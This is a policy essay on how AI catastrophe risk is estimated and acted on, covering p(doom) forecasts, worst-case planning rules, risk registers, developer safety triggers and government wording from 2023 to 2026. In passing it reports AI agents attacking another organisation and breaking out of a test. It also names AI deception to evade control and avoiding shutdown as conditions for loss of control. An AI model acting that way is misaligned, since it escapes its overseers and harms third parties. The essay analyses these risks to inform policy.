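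Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about incentives is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They conclude that someone with a wide range of estimates does best to report a figure near the top of it. That is true, but such a figure need not be biased. If I think the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 per cent, the average is about 0.5 per cent. This is near the top of my range on a logarithmic scale, and it is also the right figure for weighing costs and benefits.

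Biases can also make estimates too low. People tend to assume that the future will resemble the present, and some avoid information that might make them feel doomed. Narayanan and Kapoor leave these biases out. A critic may do that when arguing against a law, but someone who wants to know the probability has to consider both kinds of error.

### What the numbers are still good for

Defenders of forecasting reply that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. "A serious risk" could mean 1 per cent to one listener and 50 to another, so two people may agree on the phrase while holding very different views. Numbers help them find out where they disagree. Suppose that a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10 per cent. Both would be more worried after an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down the American power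 grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance and, if it happened, would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The worried person gives it an 80 per cent chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2 per cent. So they also disagree about the next few years, and events can settle that part of the dispute.

Using numbers also makes it easier to spot inconsistencies that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. The sceptic gives the attack a 1 per cent chance, and extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance if it happens. Together these imply at least a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, so the sceptic can't consistently put the total at one in a million.

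Another argument for numbers is that they make forecasters accountable. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. The invasion began on 24 February. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by the speed of AI progress should likewise lose some credibility when they predict what it will lead to. This check works only for near-term predictions, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to. They would like forecasters to predict the effects of AI on jobs or military spending, for example.

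A government that rejects the numbers still has to decide whether to restrict AI, and either decision makes sense only for some range of probabilities. In the earlier example, where a pause would be worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe were above five per cent, a minister who rejects the pause on grounds of cost is acting as though the chance were lower than that. A minister who refuses to state a figure still makes this assumption, but it is harder for others to challenge.

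Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government has to justify its use of power to the people it restricts, and "our experts' intuition is 3 per cent" is not a justification. I think that is right, but telling people worried about extinction that the government's intuition is zero would be just as unsatisfactory. A number nobody can derive from evidence can still show what a policy assumes, but it should not persuade anyone that the assumption is true.

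### Ranges and averages

Since the estimates are so uncertain, many people would rather see a range than a single figure, but a range needs an explanation too. Neither Carlsmith's range nor the tournament's sets limits on the true risk. Carlsmith's 1 to 40 per cent comes from choosing low values for all his steps or high values for all of them. The tournament's 0.25 to 12 per cent covers only the middle half of the AI experts' answers.

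A range is enough to decide on a policy if the break-even probability lies outside it. The audits in the earlier example break even at a probability of only 0.005 per cent, well below the experts' range, but the pause breaks even at five per cent, which is within it. To decide about the pause, someone has to judge how much weight each part of the range deserves.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates ran 5,000 simulations with the survey of 42 people, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplying the answers. The risk was below 3 per cent in about half of the simulations, and 50 per cent or more in about 5 per cent of them. A single low answer makes the product small, and a high answer elsewhere cannot make up for it, because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. Bates prefers to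 show the whole spread of results, but also gives a headline figure of 1.6 per cent, which is their geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n results). The simple product of the averages is 18.7 per cent.

Bates's conclusion that people worried about AI have systematically overestimated the risk doesn't follow. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, or hard to control, with a 30 per cent risk. The geometric mean of these risks is 1.7 per cent. But in 2,000 such worlds, half of each kind, we should expect about 301 catastrophes, so the probability is about 15 per cent. A break-even calculation should use this ordinary average, which would justify the pause, while 1.7 per cent would not. In Bates's simulations the ordinary average is still close to 18.7 per cent, because the answers were drawn independently. The geometric mean summarises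 the same results differently and gives no new evidence about AI.

Bates is right that the average can hide what we most need to know. In the example, the average risk is 15 per cent, but the actual risk is either higher or lower. A pause would be wasteful if AI is easy to control and urgently needed if it is hard, so research to find out which is true could be very valuable. Bates recommends spending much more on such research and preparing separate plans for a high-risk and a low-risk world.

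Bates acknowledges a weakness in the simulations, which assume that answers to different questions are unrelated. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy may also think that a misbehaving system would be easy to contain, but the simulations combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment. If the answers are correlated, the distribution of results could be quite different, and even the ordinary average would change.

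### Questions to put to any figure

Figures that people quote side by side often answer different questions:

| Figure | Event | By when | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% (Carlsmith) | AI that seeks power permanently disempowers humanity | 2070 | Six steps multiplied, later revised |
| 6.25% (Cappelen and colleagues) | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of meaningful choice | A few thousand years | Four even chances multiplied |
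| 3% and 0.38% (tournament) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Medians of AI experts and superforecasters |
| 20% and 0.12% (follow-up) | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | Two groups chosen for disagreeing |
| 18.7% or 1.6% (Bates) | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI, if someone builds general AI | No date | The same survey of 42 people, averaged in two ways |

Probability estimates depend on how the event is defined. People could survive the catastrophe Carlsmith describes, so his figure can be higher than an estimate of extinction without contradicting it. An event's name may also suggest much more than its definition requires. Narayanan and Kapoor found that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but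 thought it meant little for policy.

An advocate who uses Cappelen and colleagues' 6.25 per cent to show urgency has to say how much of the danger comes soon. If it were spread evenly over 3,000 years, which nobody thinks it is, the probability for the next two years would be only about 0.004 per cent.

A p(doom) may already allow for the policy under discussion. One imaginary person in the survival-stories paper gives a ban a 20 per cent chance of saving humanity and arrives at a p(doom) of 21.6 per cent. To argue for a ban, that person should start from the probability without one, which is 27 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the chance of doom under a particular safety strategy may be more useful for choosing between strategies.

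Readers can check the method behind an estimate by asking who gave the figure, how those people were chosen, and whether they would give the same answer in the form "1 in X". If the estimate multiplies several steps, readers can ask for the probability of each step and whether it allows for the earlier steps having happened, then redo the arithmetic. For example, Cappelen and colleagues describe a pessimist who gives each survival story a chance of between 5 and 25 per cent. They report a p(doom) of roughly 24 to 81 per cent, but the lower figure should be 32 per cent.

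## Setting a trigger for action without a probability

Long before anyone worried about AI, regulators and planners had to act on possible disasters that had no agreed probability. Some agreed on the worst case they would plan for. Others set a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that makes a particular measure mandatory. Depending on the trigger, the measure is required either when someone shows that the condition holds or when nobody can rule it out.

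### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to decide how close to cities companies could build nuclear reactors, and it had almost no accidents to learn from. It based this decision on the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that engineers considered believable. It accepted a site if people nearby would be tolerably safe in such an accident.

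*The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history of the early nuclear industry, describes how the AEC turned this idea into a rule in April 1962. The rule did not require a company to estimate the probability of the accident. The company calculated how much radioactive material the accident would release, then planned an exclusion area with no residents and a low-population zone around it, using dose limits of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid.

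The AEC judged likelihood when it decided which accidents were "credible". The calculation assumed that the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, would hold. An accident that broke it open would have been far worse, but the AEC did not count that as credible. This was reasonable for small reactors. During the 1960s companies ordered much larger ones, and the AEC's advisers realised that melted fuel might get through the containment. Regulators then relied more on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown, so they needed to know how likely the cooling was to fail.

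AEC officials also wanted a number because they hoped to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. Until the late 1960s, engineers had neither the data nor an accepted method for calculating one. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, who proposed to add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of failures. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, was persuaded but wondered whether they dared to undertake such a study yet, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

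Rasmussen used fault trees, which start from a failure such as the loss of cooling and work back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 times they are needed, and either one is enough to cool the reactor. If they fail independently, both will fail once in a million times. But if both run on one power supply that fails once in 10,000 times, the cooling will fail about a hundred times as often, and an analyst who overlooks the shared supply will greatly underestimate the risk.

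The study appeared in 1975 and met such strong criticism that the NRC disavowed its executive summary. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Planning for the maximum credible accident had focused attention on the sudden break of a very large pipe. At Three Mile Island a small valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood the problem cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than large breaks did. So the study pointed towards the right kind of accident, although Hansson later found that it had predicted far too few meltdowns. The NRC now describes probabilistic assessment as one of its most powerful tools, but still requires plants to withstand a fixed list of accidents.

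The nuclear industry still commonly used the phrase "maximum credible accident" until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, as Mounfield notes in a study of where nuclear plants are built. The trouble with the larger reactors is the more useful warning for AI. If regulators settle on a maximum credible accident for today's models, they will have to reconsider it for each more capable generation.

### The American worst-case rule

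The National Environmental Policy Act has required American federal agencies since 1970 to describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued a rule for cases where important information was missing:

1. The agency had to obtain the information if the cost was not exorbitant.
2. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to obtain the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of possible harm.
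3. If it went ahead, it had to describe a worst case and indicate how probable or improbable that was.

For a proposed oil port, the worst case might be a tanker losing its entire cargo. Under the rule, an agency could still approve the port once it had described the spill. But agencies resented the time and expense, and, as with Clarke's worst cases, they had no obvious place to stop.

The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) withdrew the requirement eight years later. Agencies instead had to evaluate "reasonably foreseeable" effects, using theories or research methods that scientists generally accepted. These effects still included low-probability catastrophes if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not "pure conjecture" and stayed within the "rule of reason", a sensible limit on how far an agency must go.

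In *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, Weiss reads the new rule as a probability threshold. That is a little misleading, because the Council set no minimum probability and expressly kept unlikely catastrophes within the rule's scope. The rule set a standard for the quality of the evidence. In practice, evidence quality and probability are hard to separate, because an official who dismisses a scenario as conjecture usually also thinks it very unlikely.

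The change reached the US Supreme Court in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service wanted to allow a ski resort in Washington State, and nobody knew how badly the development would affect a herd of mule deer. An appeal court had ordered the Service to analyse the worst case anyway, using reasonable projections. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that order. It held that the Act itself had never required a worst-case analysis, and it accepted the Council's view that the old rule had given too much weight to highly speculative harms.

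The 1986 rule is no longer in force either. The Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act, effective April 2025, and left agencies to follow their own procedures. But Congress wrote "reasonably foreseeable" effects into the Act itself in 2023, so the limit still applies.

The 1986 test would be hard to apply to an AI catastrophe. There is credible evidence that AI agents can break out of a test and attack other organisations. There are detailed arguments that AI could cause human extinction, but there is no generally accepted method for predicting a future system's goals. Officials could therefore disagree in good faith about whether an analysis of extinction is a theoretical approach or conjecture. An advocate who wants a similar rule for AI should ask for wording that specifies what kinds of argument count as evidence.

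### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government publishes a National Risk Register to help emergency planners, with a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Experts from industry, universities, charities and local bodies review the scenarios. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill, although the government acknowledges that the true share could be higher or lower.

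Officials use likelihood first to exclude the extremes and then to place the remaining scenario in one of five bands, from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent. They assess likelihood over two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else. The pandemic falls in the band from 5 to 25 per cent. A band is much easier to agree on than a single figure, and it is very useful to planners.

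A band applies only to the scenario it describes. If officials assumed that nine-tenths of the population would fall ill, the impact would be greater but the likelihood lower. Someone can therefore make a danger look remote by choosing an extreme version of it, or pressing by choosing a milder one. Readers who are shown only one scenario can't see this choice. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the method behind the register, recommends using scenario-building techniques to explore uncertainty actively.

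The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July, lists 95 risks and linked scenarios, including new ones about cyberattacks on data infrastructure and water supplies. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links these additions partly to the rapid spread of AI, and stresses that the register is a planning tool, not a prediction. The government classes AI itself as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security or prosperity, and not as one of the acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers AI alongside biodiversity loss and pollution.

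This classification suits Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe better than a sudden loss of control. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer, that such scenarios were already in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He did not promise to include them in the next register. Some civil servants have therefore considered the possibility, but a hospital or water company that plans from the public register has no such scenario to prepare for. The public version also leaves out some sensitive material, so the omission does not show that the government has no plan.

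OpenAI's agents had finished their attack on Hugging Face the day before the register came out, but the attack was not yet public. In October, Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reported that the government was working with its cybersecurity and AI institutes on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Planners who disagree about the risk of extinction could still agree on a reasonable worst case for such an incident. It could start from the July attack and assume, for example, that the target was a hospital network and that the developer took a month instead of a week to identify its agents.

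### If-then commitments

A worst case helps planners decide what to prepare for, but developers also need a way to decide when to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, proposed one in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. An if-then commitment has the form "if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place". The developer also commits to delaying the model if the safeguards are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure customers could not easily get that help from it.

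For this to work, the developer has to describe the capability clearly enough to test for it, and test early and often enough to detect it before the model is in use. The developer also has to know which safeguards would be adequate and how long they take to build.

The commitment is attractive because people can agree on it while disagreeing about the danger. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever have the capability expects to give up almost nothing by making the promise, while someone who expects the capability next year gets a safeguard in time. Neither has to accept the other's p(doom), and nobody has to slow down until a test result justifies it. But the sceptic's agreement may be shallow. Once a model comes close to the threshold, the safeguard becomes a real burden, and the two may disagree about whether the model has crossed it.

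### What companies did when they could not rule it out

Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its trigger for moving up a level was stricter than in the simple formula. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to adopt the next level if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

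In May 2025 this applied to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The threshold concerned whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on the important tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous, and it reserved the right to relax the protections if further tests were reassuring. The British government had used similar wording about AI in 2023.

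The safeguards were meant to prevent misuse and theft of the model. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. To prevent theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave its systems. The file that makes up a model is very large, so this limit would slow a theft and give the company time to notice.

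OpenAI has a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework. Under the version it published in April 2025, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needed adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model needed them during development as well. In cybersecurity, High covered a model that could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical covered one that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI invoked these levels several times, at first only as a precaution:

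| Date | Model | What the company concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Added classifiers and security controls, then released it |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | No definitive evidence of High capability in biology, but treated as High | Added safeguards against biological misuse, then released it |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Treated as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Added monitoring and vetted access for security work, then released it |
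| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), unreleased | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Paused internal work that did not meet stronger controls |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, with full access for a small group |

Reuters reported the August statement in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI announced the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later. In these cases, the trigger determined which safeguards came with the release or, in August, which internal work could continue, but it never kept a model off the market.

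This largely explains why "cannot rule out" was enough. If the fear is unfounded, a company that adds classifiers loses only some computing power and annoys a few legitimate biologists whose questions it wrongly blocks. It is hard to think of a comparable disaster that the classifiers might cause, so the precaution passes Hansson's symmetry tests easily. "Cannot rule out" would be a much weaker argument for halting training, which does not pass those tests so easily.

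"Cannot rule out" also cannot be meant literally, because nobody can be certain that any given model won't help someone make a weapon. When Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it said it had ruled out the need for the level above. It must have meant that it was confident enough, but it did not say how confident that was. The company still judges likelihood, without stating a probability, when it decides how much help is "significant" and how far below a threshold is "sufficiently far".

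### When the tests stop giving an answer

A trigger of this kind works well while most models clearly fail the tests. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that 99 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of harmless ones pass a biology test. A model that fails has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the developer can reasonably rule it out. A model that passes has a 69 per cent chance. Now suppose that models learn more biology, so that 90 per cent of harmless ones pass too. A model that passes then has an 11 per cent chance of being dangerous, hardly more than the 10 per cent chance it had before the test. Nearly every model now sets off the trigger, so it barely helps the developer tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

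Explaining a rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

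Harder tests would help for a while. The most useful ones would directly measure what the threshold is about, which is whether novices with the model get further than novices without it. Those tests are also the slowest to run. A regulator could require developers to wait for the results, but that would amount to a temporary halt.

The same difficulty arose over AI that could automate AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than an earlier one. In May 2025, the company had adopted the whole next level of safeguards because it was in doubt about a threshold.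 This time it decided its doubt was not great enough to justify doing so. The decision may have been correct, but outsiders had no fixed standard to check it against.

Ambiguity also made the trigger less persuasive to others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would convince governments and rival companies to act as well, but found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for joint action. A company may reasonably take an easy precaution because it cannot exclude a danger, but that alone gives a competitor little reason to take a burdensome one.

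### Who can rewrite the trigger

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy, which had committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that the company had dropped this commitment but had not lowered any existing safeguards.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For an AI system that could greatly speed up research, the recommendations include protection against theft by the best-resourced states, and strong arguments that even malicious insiders could not use the system to cause a catastrophe. The company promises less for itself, saying it will pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and publish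 a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It describes the goals in its safety plan as public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends the change as a response to a collective problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Some of the safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop, possibly for a long time, if it reached a capability level that required such safeguards without having them.

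Opponents of a halt by a single country make the same argument, and it has some force. But the competition was already well known in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company and its rivals are not pausing, and Anthropic withdrew the commitment for that situation. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless. Calling these promises worthless goes too far, because the ASL-3 safeguards exist and Anthropic built them partly to comply with its own policy. Still, the episode shows that people should expect a company to keep to a voluntary trigger only while it can tolerate the consequences.

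Smaller changes can matter too. On 14 May 2025, about a week before Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic dropped protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard the model would soon have to meet. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company that month for an earlier departure from its policy. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy. One clarified that the company was free to pause whenever it thought fit, as it would have been without any policy. Another revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes this quickly, and Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. But Anthropic both rewrites the trigger and has to obey it. OpenAI is in the same position, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI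 planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

A legislature could take this power away by putting the trigger into law. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but this leaves developers to choose their own thresholds. A stricter law would name a body independent of the developers to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and would state what happens when the tests are inconclusive. The trigger can be sensitive if the developer must then add safeguards by default, but if it must stop, legislators will have to decide how much doubt is enough, and will be arguing about probability again. Anthropic now thinks that outside bodies should judge whether developers' arguments for safety are adequate.

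The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave companies a simpler trigger in October 2026, according to Tech.eu: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He said the government would legislate wherever necessary, but for now each company decides what counts as adequate control.

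## How governments worded the risk from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, politicians, officials and expert panels in several countries have tried to say how serious the risk from AI is. We can compare their texts by whether they call a catastrophe possible, whether they give any likelihood, and what action they conclude is needed.

### 2023: a danger nobody could rule out

In October 2023, just before it hosted the first global summit on AI safety, Britain published a set of papers on frontier AI. The most careful wording about extinction is in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which the Government Office for Science wrote after consulting more than 50 experts. The office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future systems could pose an existential threat, and added that "many experts see this as highly unlikely". To pose such a threat, the office wrote, AI systems would have to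 outpace the measures meant to contain them, gain control over critical systems, and be able to avoid being switched off.

In Betz's terms, the office said only that nobody had ruled out the danger, though its three conditions also outline a mechanism. It reported other people's opinions of the likelihood and gave none of its own. The paper is explicitly not government policy and recommends no response, but it lists options such as requiring developers to report large training runs and assess their safety.

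The phrase "highly unlikely" may give readers little idea of the size of a risk. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a companion paper, has a scale that assigns percentages to such phrases. A "remote chance" is 0 to 5 per cent, "highly unlikely" is 10 to 20, and "almost certain" is 95 to 100. If the experts in the other paper had used this scale, "highly unlikely" would have put the chance of an existential threat at 10 per cent or more, the level that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. They almost certainly meant something much lower, because that paper also describes their view as "very low likelihood", but a reader cannot tell whether they meant one in fifty or one in a million. Even "remote chance" would not have helped much, because it covers both 0.005 per cent, where the audits in the earlier example break even,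 and 5 per cent, where the pause does.

Presenting the papers on 26 October, Rishi Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. But he argued that leaders had to act "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", because the consequences would be so serious and many of the biggest developers were warning of the risks. This is very close to a purely possibilistic argument, since he mentioned the low likelihood but did not let it weaken the case for acting.

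In his speech, Sunak announced a government institute to test new AI models and said he would propose an international panel of experts inspired by the IPCC. He refused to "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He therefore treated uncertainty as a reason both to study AI and not to restrict it. These positions are consistent, because study is far less burdensome than restriction, but they justify waiting only if the government can expect to understand the technology before the danger arrives. The speech also shows that the government had aims besides safety, since Sunak had put £100 million into a safety taskforce but was putting almost £1 billion into a supercomputer.

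*Frontier AI*, the UK government's main discussion paper for the summit, concludes that more research is necessary. It describes the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits. It therefore puts first the harm of failing to use AI, a possibility that opponents of restriction usually raise. Bengio and Narayanan commented on the paper as members of its review panel, although it does not claim to represent their views.

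At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It recognises a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but gives no likelihood. The governments called it "especially urgent" to better understand the risks and how to address them. They promised to cooperate on research and to develop policies that could differ by country, but did not commit to any restrictions. China and the United States both joined. Governments with such different interests can easily agree that a catastrophe is possible, but would have found it much harder to agree on a probability or a law.

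### Warnings beside binding rules

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023), in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, quoted a sentence that hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed in May, which called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. She did not say how likely extinction was. She spoke of a "narrowing window of opportunity" and asked the European Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, as soon as possible. She also wanted a global panel on AI, similar to the IPCC.

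The EU's AI Act restricts companies and bans some uses of AI. But the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the researchers' warning, so fear of extinction cannot explain why it exists. In December 2023, negotiators agreed to add duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the warning may have helped those who wanted these duties. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it gives no probability for an AI catastrophe.

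The American government imposed duties on frontier developers sooner, with much drier wording. President Biden's order of 30 October, printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), concerned models that could perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
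- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

Until officials set a more exact definition, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, protection against theft and safety test results. Biden's officials did not have to show that any of the three dangers was probable, because they were asking only for information. The threshold was easy to apply, since developers know roughly how much computing power they have used.

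### 2024: likelihoods from the House of Lords

In February 2024 a British parliamentary committee stated likelihoods for fixed periods, which the governments had avoided doing. Its report, the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI*, used the National Risk Register's scale of harm, on which a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The committee expected the most immediate security risks, including cyberattacks, terrorism and disinformation, to range from minor to moderate over three years, where "moderate" means at most 200 deaths. It thought a catastrophe was unlikely within three years but could not rule one out.

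The committee treated existential risk separately. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* quotes its conclusion that it was "almost certain" such risks would not materialise within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within a decade. This is much more useful than "cannot be ruled out", because it separates whether the danger is real from whether it is near. But on the British government's scale, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent, which would leave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an existential risk materialising by 2034. If the committee had believed this, it would hardly have asked the government to worry less. It probably meant a far smaller chance, which a percentage would have made clear.

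SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) reports that the committee thought ministers had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and wanted more attention to opportunities and near-term risks. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against too much caution over distant and improbable dangers, as Greenberg reports in *House of Lords Warns UK Could Miss Out on AI Goldrush*. The government would still have a duty to monitor every eventuality, which is a reasonable response to a small probability.

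When the Lords debated the report in November 2024, one peer objected to the three-year horizon, though the same peer was deeply worried about the speed of development and the lack of regulation almost everywhere outside the EU (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). The objection is a good one, because if a law takes two years to pass and another year to come into force, a three-year forecast covers little more than the time needed to prepare.

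The expert panel that Sunak had proposed, chaired by Bengio, published its interim report in May 2024. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes a wide range of possible futures, from very good to very bad, and says that experts disagree about how plausible a loss of control is. This gives readers no reason to lean either way, whereas the British wording of 2023, that many experts consider the danger highly unlikely, inclines readers to dismiss it.

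### Newsom's veto

California came closest to a restrictive law. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, yearly independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

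Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and he did not say that one was impossible or too unlikely to matter. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give people a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

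Newsom therefore accepted that a catastrophe was possible and would be grave, and even that action was urgent. He rejected only the claim that this justified the bill. His reasons are open to question, since a law that covers only the largest models may still be worth having if those models are the most likely to cause a catastrophe, and the legislature could have covered others later. Large technology companies had also lobbied against the bill, so his veto message may not fully explain his decision.

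### 2025: the evidence dilemma and the Paris summit

Bengio's panel published its first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The report described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments will often have to decide before they have much evidence about a risk, because AI can improve quickly and unexpectedly. Measures taken early may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm.

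Both mistakes in the dilemma are possible, so the dilemma alone doesn't establish which one a government should risk. That depends on how likely and harmful each mistake is, and on whether the government could correct it later. People who cite the dilemma sometimes leave out one half. For example, Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* explains it by saying that acting too slowly leaves societies vulnerable, which makes it sound like a simple argument for speed. The panel mentioned two ways to make the choice less stark. Governments and companies can set triggers in advance, and governments can require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

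The panel again gave no probability of losing control of AI. It reported that experts broadly agreed existing systems could not cause such a loss, but disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it moderately unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe.

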